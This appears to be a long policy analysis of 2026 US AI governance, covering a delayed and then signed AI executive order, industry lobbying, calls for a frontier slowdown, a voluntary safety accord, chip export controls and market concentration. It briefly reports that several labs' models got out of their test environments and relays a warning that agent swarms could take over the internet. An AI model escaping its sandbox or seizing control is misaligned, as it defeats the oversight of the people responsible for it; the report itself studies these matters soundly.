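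Sacks had also objected to regulation for reasons that did not depend on China. On his podcast earlier that month, he said that pre-release approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that he accepted the danger from Mythos as legitimate but accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using it to build a permanent bureaucracy.

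### Who lobbied for and against the order

Semafor reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office. Musk called the *Post*'s similar account false. He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta also said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Sacks did not respond to a request for comment from Cai and colleagues.

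The reports differ on the timing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) puts all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Silicon override* puts Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the postponement but before he told his staff that the order could not go forward. The later timing fits both denials. It would mean neither Musk nor Zuckerberg caused the postponement, though they could still have hardened Trump's decision. The evidence about Sacks is much stronger, because several officials described his call and nobody has denied it.

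OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, and its chief lobbyist, Christopher Lehane, had publicly supported working with the government on safe deployment. Kahn reports that Anthropic also favoured the voluntary reviews. But Cai and colleagues report that unnamed industry officials asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14, and one of their sources said that industry also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wrote to Trump that week calling for the government to test and approve powerful models before release, which went well beyond the draft.

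All the companies had money at stake, as did Sacks, who is a venture capitalist. Meta and Musk's xAI train advanced models, and a review could have delayed their sales. OpenAI and Anthropic were already limiting access to their most capable models, so a delay would have hurt them less than a company planning to release a similar model immediately. Anthropic might also have gained a more predictable process than the one it was facing over Mythos. But only models above the NSA's threshold would have been reviewed, so the review would have affected the companies with the strongest models first. It is hard to predict from self-interest alone which companies would support such an order.

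### What the White House changed

Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in private on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, finds two notable differences from the May draft. The signed order would give the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, and would add the commerce secretary to the consultations. The other changes are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government". Neither version names China, though both promise "global AI dominance".

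If an objection affected the outcome, we would expect the White House to have changed something in response. The table compares the reported objections with the signed order.

| Objection | Who reportedly raised it | What was different on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews would slow innovation and help China | Sacks, and Trump in public | 30 days instead of 90 |
| 90 days is too long for such a fast-moving industry | Industry officials, who wanted 14 days | 30 days instead of 90 |
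| A voluntary review could become mandatory | Sacks and industry leaders | Nothing: both texts rule out a licensing requirement |
| Companies would have to hold back minor updates | Sacks | Nothing |
| A future administration could abuse the system | Sacks | Nothing |
| The Treasury lacks the expertise to lead | An industry source quoted by Axios | The Treasury kept its role, but the commerce secretary joined the consultations |
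| Several chief executives could not attend the signing | People familiar with the planning | Trump held no ceremony |

Sacks may have won less in those twelve days than early reports suggested. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a source who credited him with the shorter window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the ban on licensing. All of these except the shorter window were already in the May draft, so Sacks can't have gained them by stopping the signing, though he could have secured them earlier in the negotiations.

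Accounts differ on how much the shorter window matters. Sacks called it a "game changer", because labs could now take part "without delaying new model releases" (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)). That is plausible if a lab already spends a month on its own final tests, since the government could look at the model at the same time. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who works at BGR, thought Sacks had won a battle and "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Sacks had an interest in calling the result a victory, and Cooksey's firm lobbies for clients who would want to know the dispute wasn't over.

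The one important change addresses the objection about China and the ordinary commercial objection equally well. A company that would lose sales to an American competitor during a 90-day wait would want a shorter wait even if it had no Chinese competitors. The comparison therefore shows that speed mattered, but it doesn't show which of the two concerns was the reason.

Trump's own words are better evidence that the race argument influenced the decision. He cited China as a reason within hours of Sacks's call, so he had heard the argument in time for it to affect the decision. But he had been making the same argument for more than a year, and he also told reporters that the order could have been a "blocker" to AI's economic benefits. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

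This last explanation doesn't account for what Trump did next. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, and executives at several of the largest AI firms told the administration that it couldn't put off an order indefinitely as their models became more powerful. Sacks joined a meeting by phone on Monday 1 June. In WIRED's account, Trump approved the order that night because he thought a 30-day window had enough industry support, and the article doesn't mention anyone reassuring him about China.

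At most, the race frame delayed the order by twelve days and helped shorten the review by 60 days. Its effect may have been smaller, since Sacks might have succeeded with his other arguments alone. To find out, a researcher would need a record of the 21 May call that showed which arguments Trump responded to.

Critics of the signed order disagreed about whether it was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that it would stay voluntary and feared that such open-ended orders give officials ever more control over AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Thierer's worry about government control gained some support that month, when the White House banned two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of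 weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The White House had to use export control law because there is no federal law on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

The ban held back two of America's most advanced models outright, which a 30-day voluntary review would not have done. An administration that believed any delay would give China the lead should have been very reluctant to impose the ban. Officials seem to accept delays for specific, immediate security threats but resist them for more general ones.

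### The call for a slowdown in September

Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, but not a halt, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast". One of his two main reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. According to Garekar, he warned that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He thought one company acting alone would not be enough, and wanted democratic governments to agree on common standards.

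Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported the call, as did Altman and Musk, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that he agreed. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected the call, citing China.

The race frame seems to have stayed in use after it stopped being useful to the labs. Even the head of OpenAI, which had tied so many of its 2025 requests to China, was now asking to go slower. But others in the industry were still on Trump's side. He called the fears about AI a "hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles and has dismissed the risks as overblown. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if labs trained models more slowly. Sacks also attacked Amodei's proposal. So the race frame didn't depend on the leading labs in September, but we can't tell whether it would have survived without any support from business.

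Amodei, too, still saw AI as a race and wanted to keep China behind. He and Trump disagreed about how much of its lead America could safely give up in order to be more cautious.

It is also unclear whether China was the reason for Trump's answer. If he thought the danger was a hoax, he had no reason to slow down, regardless of what China was doing. He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He may have distrusted Anthropic as a source, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk earlier that year after it refused to give the military permission to use its models for all lawful purposes. But that dispute can't explain why he also dismissed Altman, Hassabis and Musk.

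### Whether the call protects the companies' lead

Like the Chinese commentators, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, suspected that a slowdown would suit whoever was ahead. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had had two consecutive profitable quarters, was beating OpenAI, and was preparing to go public while talking of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks of AI worse, but objects mainly to letting the industry police itself.

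Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture and also pointed out that AI companies could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That risk gives a company a selfish reason to be careful and to want its competitors to be equally careful, so that it doesn't lose customers to them. Sacks wrote that if the unreleased models were so frightening, Anthropic should slow down by itself and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

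Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, though one that froze everyone in place would have left OpenAI and xAI behind Anthropic. Their agreement is evidence against the theory that the call was only a way for Anthropic to keep its position. It doesn't rule out that a general slowdown could protect all these companies together, since they are all ahead of start-ups and most Chinese labs. Trump had also made it clear for years that he didn't want to slow down, so anyone who publicly endorsed the proposal could get credit for responsibility with little risk of having to do anything.

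The details of a slowdown would help show whether a leading AI company mainly wanted to protect its lead or mainly feared its own models. If it wanted to protect its lead, it would want limits that restrict rivals as they catch up but exempt its own products. A company motivated mainly by fear would accept limits that apply first to the most capable model, which would usually be its own.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

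On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

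1. They monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

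The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The part about breaking into systems was topical because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

The Accord neither limits how fast companies may develop AI nor creates any legal duties, although it says legislation might eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, an arrangement Karpf had warned against two weeks earlier.

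Amodei got some of the outside scrutiny he had asked for, but no slowdown. In June, too, Trump had accepted a review once Sacks was satisfied that it wouldn't hold up releases. In both cases he agreed to oversight that would cause little delay. We would expect this of a president who feared losing to China, but also of one who wanted the AI boom to continue for the sake of the economy. Huang signed the commitments two weeks after publicly siding with Trump against the people who were worried, which suggests that they require little of the companies.

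If a company gave an independent auditor real access and published the audit's results, the Accord would make it harder for the company to hide a problem, even though the government couldn't force it to stop work.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, Amodei partly answered Sacks's challenge to slow down alone by announcing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay affects pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is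 Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's own wait is at most about a quarter of that. This could mean that the company is willing to give up some speed but afraid of giving up more than its rivals, or that it wants to look careful without slowing down much. Such waits slow the company with the best model the most, because it has the most to gain from using that model for research.

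Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and its competitors had not stopped. The forecasters favour a far longer slowdown, so they have some reason to describe this one as small. But if they are right, the delay can't have helped China much either, and critics can't argue both that a pause gives away the lead and that it makes no difference to progress.

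On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text.

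Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. A lab could then make its models more capable in ways perplexity doesn't capture while staying within the limit. By early December the two companies agreed that some limit was needed, but not on how to measure it.

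Both companies still worried about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland, who responded for the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious about a deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so America can't do it safely without China's cooperation. But if negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have America resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Even people who want a much longer pause than Amodei accept that China limits how long America can hold back alone. Unlike Trump, they treat that limit as a reason to negotiate.

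### Talks with China

The Trump administration was also negotiating with China, in a small way. Bessent had wanted to discuss a framework for advanced AI earlier in the year, but according to WIRED those talks were on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy. The June order, which Sacks had opposed because he feared losing to China, therefore cleared the way for the talks. Bessent worked on a channel for reporting AI incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping.

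The White House announced the channel and the wider dialogue late on 25 September, less than two weeks after Trump had said that whoever wins AI wins. Berkowitz notes that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. That comparison makes the agreement easier to reconcile with the idea of a race, since rivals can set up a hotline because they expect to remain rivals. Neither the dialogue nor anything else the White House announced in September required either country to slow down.

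Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). He may have meant that he would discuss accidents but not accept shared limits, which roughly matches the agreement. The September announcement left open what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

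## Case study of chip exports, where companies use the same claim for opposite ends

Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from Chinese labs so that America stays ahead in AI, while Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and says this would do the same. Since 2022 the American government has both tightened and loosened its export rules, and officials have cited competition with China as a reason for both.

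### How chip controls work

Training a large language model takes an enormous number of multiplications, which a lab divides among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A lab with slower chips needs more of them, more electricity and more time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes rapid growth in the speed and memory of Nvidia's chips. A country that can buy only chips below a fixed performance level and can't make better ones therefore falls further behind every year.

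The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, requires companies to get a licence to sell China chips above certain performance thresholds. The main measure of performance is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The bureau also restricts chipmaking machines, most importantly the lithography systems of the Dutch company ASML.

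Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under the thresholds. It began in late 2022 with the A800, a cut-down version of its older A100. In 2023 it added the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. After the Bureau extended the restrictions to cover these chips in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but is still very useful for running trained models.

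Controls also depend on facts that officials can't easily check. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they would have to verify who uses a chip after its sale, whether it has been shipped on through another country, and whether a Chinese company is renting it over the internet or combining many weaker chips to the same effect.

### The argument for denying China chips

Amodei argues that whoever builds very powerful AI first could dominate others economically and militarily. Chinese labs have the engineers and data to build it, but not enough advanced chips, and China can't yet make enough itself. Each chip America sells to China therefore reduces what may be America's only remaining advantage. Axios quotes Amodei as saying that selling them is "mortgaging our future as a country".

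Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so a ban costs it no sales. It does have Chinese competitors, some of which give their models away. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that export controls don't stop those models from competing with American ones around the world. A chip ban would still make their successors harder to train. Anthropic also buys a lot of computing power, which might cost it less if Chinese companies weren't bidding for the same chips.

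In June 2026 the White House also used export law against Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere could have access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Amodei still asked for chip controls that September. This is slight evidence that he believes in them, though controls on Nvidia's products hurt Anthropic much less than controls on its own.

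### The argument for selling them

Nvidia argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", as Transformer reports. The reasoning is that developers who build on one company's chips and software find it expensive to switch. If America refused to sell, Chinese developers would have to learn to use Huawei's chips, and their purchases would pay for better ones that Huawei would eventually sell to other countries. David Sacks concluded that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. AMD's head, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but saw an opportunity to get American technology "out into the world".

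Nvidia and AMD would earn money from chip sales to China. When the government began requiring licences for the H20 in 2025, Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory. By late 2026, China contributed about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), while its total revenue rose 103% from $57 billion a year earlier. Nvidia would gain mostly from future sales in a very large market. Sacks doesn't sell chips, but Transformer lists him as an investor in Amazon, Meta, Palantir and xAI. Amazon and Meta belong to an industry council that has opposed stronger controls, while Palantir has asked for strict ones.

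Whether it makes sense to sell Nvidia chips to China depends heavily on how soon AGI will arrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Huawei can supply Chinese labs with 100,000 good chips a year and Nvidia would sell them another 300,000. With the sales, the labs would get four times as many new chips in the first year. Suppose also that Huawei's output would grow by 50% a year without competition from Nvidia, but by only 10% with it. Refusing to sell would then leave the labs with fewer new chips in each of the first four years, and more in each year after that. Someone who expects AGI within those four years should want to refuse, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades has a reason to sell. The case for selling fails if Beijing makes companies buy from Huawei regardless of what Nvidia offers.

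### From the 2022 controls to the deals of 2025

In public, Biden's officials defended the October 2022 controls on military grounds, without appealing to either version of the race. The Bureau said the 2022 rules and their 2023 update kept chips "critical for military advantage" from China, and cited China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. But Transformer reports that belief in a race to AGI also shaped the policy. Jason Matheny, who helped shape the controls with Chhabra, had done research at Oxford on threats to humanity's survival.

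In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers of access to American chips. Officials invoked the diffusion race to defend these limits on sales. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it is essential that the world's AI "runs on American rails".

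Nvidia opposed the rule, and in May the Trump administration announced plans to drop it. The Bureau now said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Kharon, a firm that researches trade and sanctions risks, noted that this matched the industry's criticisms. The administration promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" instead, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Both administrations said they wanted other countries to use American AI, but they disagreed about whether caps on chip sales would help.

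Trump's officials had blocked the H20 that spring, but reversed themselves in July after Jensen Huang lobbied Trump. Phenomenal World reports that Huang argued it was better for America if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The similarity suggests that Lutnick got the argument from Huang, but he could also have got it from Sacks, who was making it inside the White House.

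The government also wanted 15% of the revenue from the Chinese sales. This share is hard to justify under either version of the race. If the chips help China build AGI first, the money is poor compensation, and if America wins by selling as many chips as possible, taxing the sales makes no sense. Some critics explained the deal as a concession by Trump before trade talks with Beijing. In December 2025, he allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance, for a 25% share. He presented that decision largely as good for American jobs and taxpayers.

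### The rules of November 2026

The government began tightening chip export rules again in 2026. On 31 May the Bureau confirmed that sellers need a licence to export advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months, though Trump's officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules.

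A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, so a data centre supplied without a licence could offer Chinese customers little more than a third of that computing power.

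Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government fears that chips will reach China from there. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those countries. The new rule also formally abolished Biden's Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls, while extending the administration's own controls to data centres everywhere.

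Officials appealed to both sides of the argument in one sentence of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), promising to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from people who would use it against the United States. The Bureau added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before in the fellow's experience. Lutnick, who had defended the H20 sales, runs the department that normally writes such rules, so the change of drafters may have mattered. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over how to regulate chip sales abroad.

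Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, four days before the Bureau released the rule. American officials suspected a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia's chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later asked who at Nvidia had known about possible breaches of export law. Megaspeed said it took its obligations under that law seriously. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the rule also changes the checks that chip factories must make on their customers, and Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had expected some of its provisions. Officials can hardly have written all of it in four days. Huang's departure may have made the rule easier to publish, because Nvidia had lost the person who persuaded Trump the year before.

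On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, and it left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Its board also set up a committee on national security and export controls. A Beijing analyst quoted by Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, thought the committee would make Nvidia safer but could lead it to restrict itself and lose its competitive edge.

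### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

The controls made advanced chips harder and riskier for Chinese companies to get, but nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's R1 discredits the controls either way. If DeepSeek obeyed them, R1 showed that a lab can do without the best American chips. If, as a House committee concluded, DeepSeek bought banned chips through Singapore, the controls don't work. But DeepSeek might have released a better model, or released R1 earlier, if it had been able to buy any chip it wanted. A control that delays a rival by a year partly succeeds, even if the rival's eventual model is impressive.

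*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip export controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a lab from publishing the weights of one it already has.

The 2026 study of China's open AI ecosystem by Jin and colleagues provides the most systematic evidence on how developers reacted. It covers the weeks around four American policy events between 2022 and 2024, three export controls and a law that subsidised American chipmaking. Jin and colleagues compared copies ("forks") of language-model projects with copies of other software projects, to separate a reaction in AI from a general rise in activity. The gap between the increases in copying in China and the United States was widest around the export controls.

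The study distinguishes the two countries crudely. The researchers counted a copy as Chinese if someone made it before about 6 p.m. Universal Time, the standard used by GitHub, the website where the projects are stored, and as American if it came later. The "Chinese" period therefore covers 18 hours of the day, including Europe's working day and the American morning. If copying had risen equally at every hour, the Chinese figure would still have risen three times as much as the American one. It rose about twelve times as much, so the longer period can't explain the whole difference, but some of the reaction that the researchers attribute to China may have come from Europeans and Americans.

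Supporters of either policy can claim most of these results:

| Result | Reading that favours denying chips | Reading that favours selling them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained strong models on H800s | The early thresholds were too loose | Chinese labs can succeed with weaker chips |
| Chinese models are only months behind | Labs smuggle chips and copy American models | The controls don't hold China back |
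| Chinese researchers work more on efficiency | They are short of computing power | Scarcity is teaching them to need America less |
| Beijing told companies not to buy the H20 | Sales won't make China dependent | Earlier controls taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers |

Beijing gave that instruction after Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials. China's internet regulator then banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. The ban can't have stayed fully in place, because Nvidia was selling to China again in 2026. Still, it weakens the argument for selling chips to China more than the argument for withholding them, since China can't become dependent on chips that its government won't let companies buy.

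Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) predict, as Nvidia does, that American pressure will speed up the move to Chinese chips. They work in China, which wants US export controls lifted, so they have as much reason as Nvidia to call the controls self-defeating.

### Interests, access and facts

As in the submissions of March 2025, a company's products predict the policy it wants better than its talk of beating China does. The two chip makers want more exports, and Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs that would buy the chips, wants fewer. Access to officials helps explain which side wins. People with views close to Anthropic's had influence under Biden, Huang and Sacks had it in July 2025, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule of November 2026. But with so few companies and decisions,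 one can easily find an interest or a contact that fits each outcome after the fact.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) adds a little evidence from a simulation in which AI models played 13 governments, companies and other groups affected by the 2022 controls. The players' positions followed their interests more than their nationality. Chinese labs, makers of chipmaking tools, the European Union and India all wanted to adjust the controls, while the simulated Chinese government preferred to keep them because they justified its drive for self-reliance. But none of the 77 coalitions the players formed included both American and Chinese members. The researchers had told the models each player's record and goals, so the result mainly shows what the models inferred from those descriptions.

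The two sides disagree at least partly about facts, such as how soon AGI will come and how quickly Huawei can improve. Sriram Krishnan, who judges the race by market share, also called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", so his view on exports follows from his forecast. Former officials from Trump's first term and other security experts signed a letter against the H20 sales. Phenomenal World describes such critics, unlike the business leaders on the other side, as true believers in a struggle with Chinese authoritarianism, so they would probably oppose the sales even if Anthropic didn't exist.

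But a disagreement about facts doesn't explain why both chip makers took the same side. If interests had no effect on what executives believed, we would expect some people at Nvidia to argue publicly for denying China chips and some at Anthropic to argue for selling them. We would also expect people to change their minds as evidence came in. In September 2026, after a year of fast progress in AI, Huang was still dismissing the risks as overblown. He may have been sincere, since interests can influence people without their noticing.

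The race frame seems to limit what companies dare to say. In submissions in March 2025, no major technology company publicly asked for permission to sell leading AI chips to China. Critics also condemned Huang when he called China hawks "unpatriotic". But by July 2025 government policy was to allow the sale of H20s, so the frame limited the reasons companies could give more than what they could get. Nvidia told Washington that America would win by selling chips to China, when it could have said simply that it wanted to serve its customers there.

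## Company size and antitrust

Companies also cite the race with China to defend their size. To judge that defence, we need to know how concentrated the AI industry is, which varies a lot between chips, cloud computing and models.

Market concentration is usually measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares. If three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the two smaller firms merged, it would rise to 5,000, even though the largest firm hadn't grown. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points, and presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it adds more than 100 points.

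### Which markets are concentrated

*Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips. *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. Nvidia dominates AI chips by both of these estimates. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' shares, and Nvidia's share alone contributes about 6,400 or 3,600 points, enough to make the market highly concentrated. The estimates probably differ because Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, which a count of sales to customers can miss.

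Nvidia's CUDA software toolkit makes switching a hassle even when a rival's chips are cheaper or faster, Koh notes.

Google is nevertheless catching up. *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was double the previous quarter's total and equal to about half the TPU capacity Google had at the end of 2025. These numbers are rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the group's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and it compares chips by their specifications on paper. AMD was also winning customers even before Jensen Huang resigned, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.

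Chinese companies held more than half of the country's AI chip market by July 2026, though Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). American export controls and Beijing's instructions to buy elsewhere gave Huawei and others customers they might not have won on quality. The rivalry between the two countries has weakened a dominant American firm, at least in this market.

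Cloud computing is less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). With smaller firms included, the index is roughly 1,360. The three leaders' combined share rose from 61% to 63% in the two years to late 2025 (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025), then fell back to 61%. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's xAI, and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. But the worldwide figures include Chinese companies that few American businesses would use, so American customers have less choice than the index suggests.

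Ownership of AI chips, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from such companies, so the firms best known for AI depend on a few larger competitors.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,770. But Menlo had put OpenAI's share at 50% two years earlier. A market can be highly concentrated and still be contested, because the index measures how large the leaders are at one moment, not how often they change places. The index is also calculated as if Google and Anthropic were independent rivals,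 although Google invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers.

| Market | Shares of the leaders | Index | Who is contesting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, worldwide, 2026 | Nvidia about 60% to 80% | At least 3,600 | Google, AMD, Amazon |
| Cloud computing, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,360 | Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and other newcomers |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Five American companies 71%, of which Google about 25% | At least 1,150 | Specialised cloud companies |
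| Models sold to businesses, end of 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | At least 2,770 | The three leaders among themselves, and makers of open models |

If talk of a race were concentrating the whole industry, we would expect these markets to move in the same direction, and they haven't. The five largest chip owners have increased their share, which fits the idea, but they also had the most cash when demand for AI took off and would probably have bought the most chips anyway.

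### The national champion argument

The argument for leaving large companies alone is that America must not lose its rivalry with China, and that winning takes computing power, data and skilled staff on a scale only very large firms can afford. On this view, if the government breaks up or restricts these firms, America loses that scale and Chinese firms gain, because China will not do the same to them.

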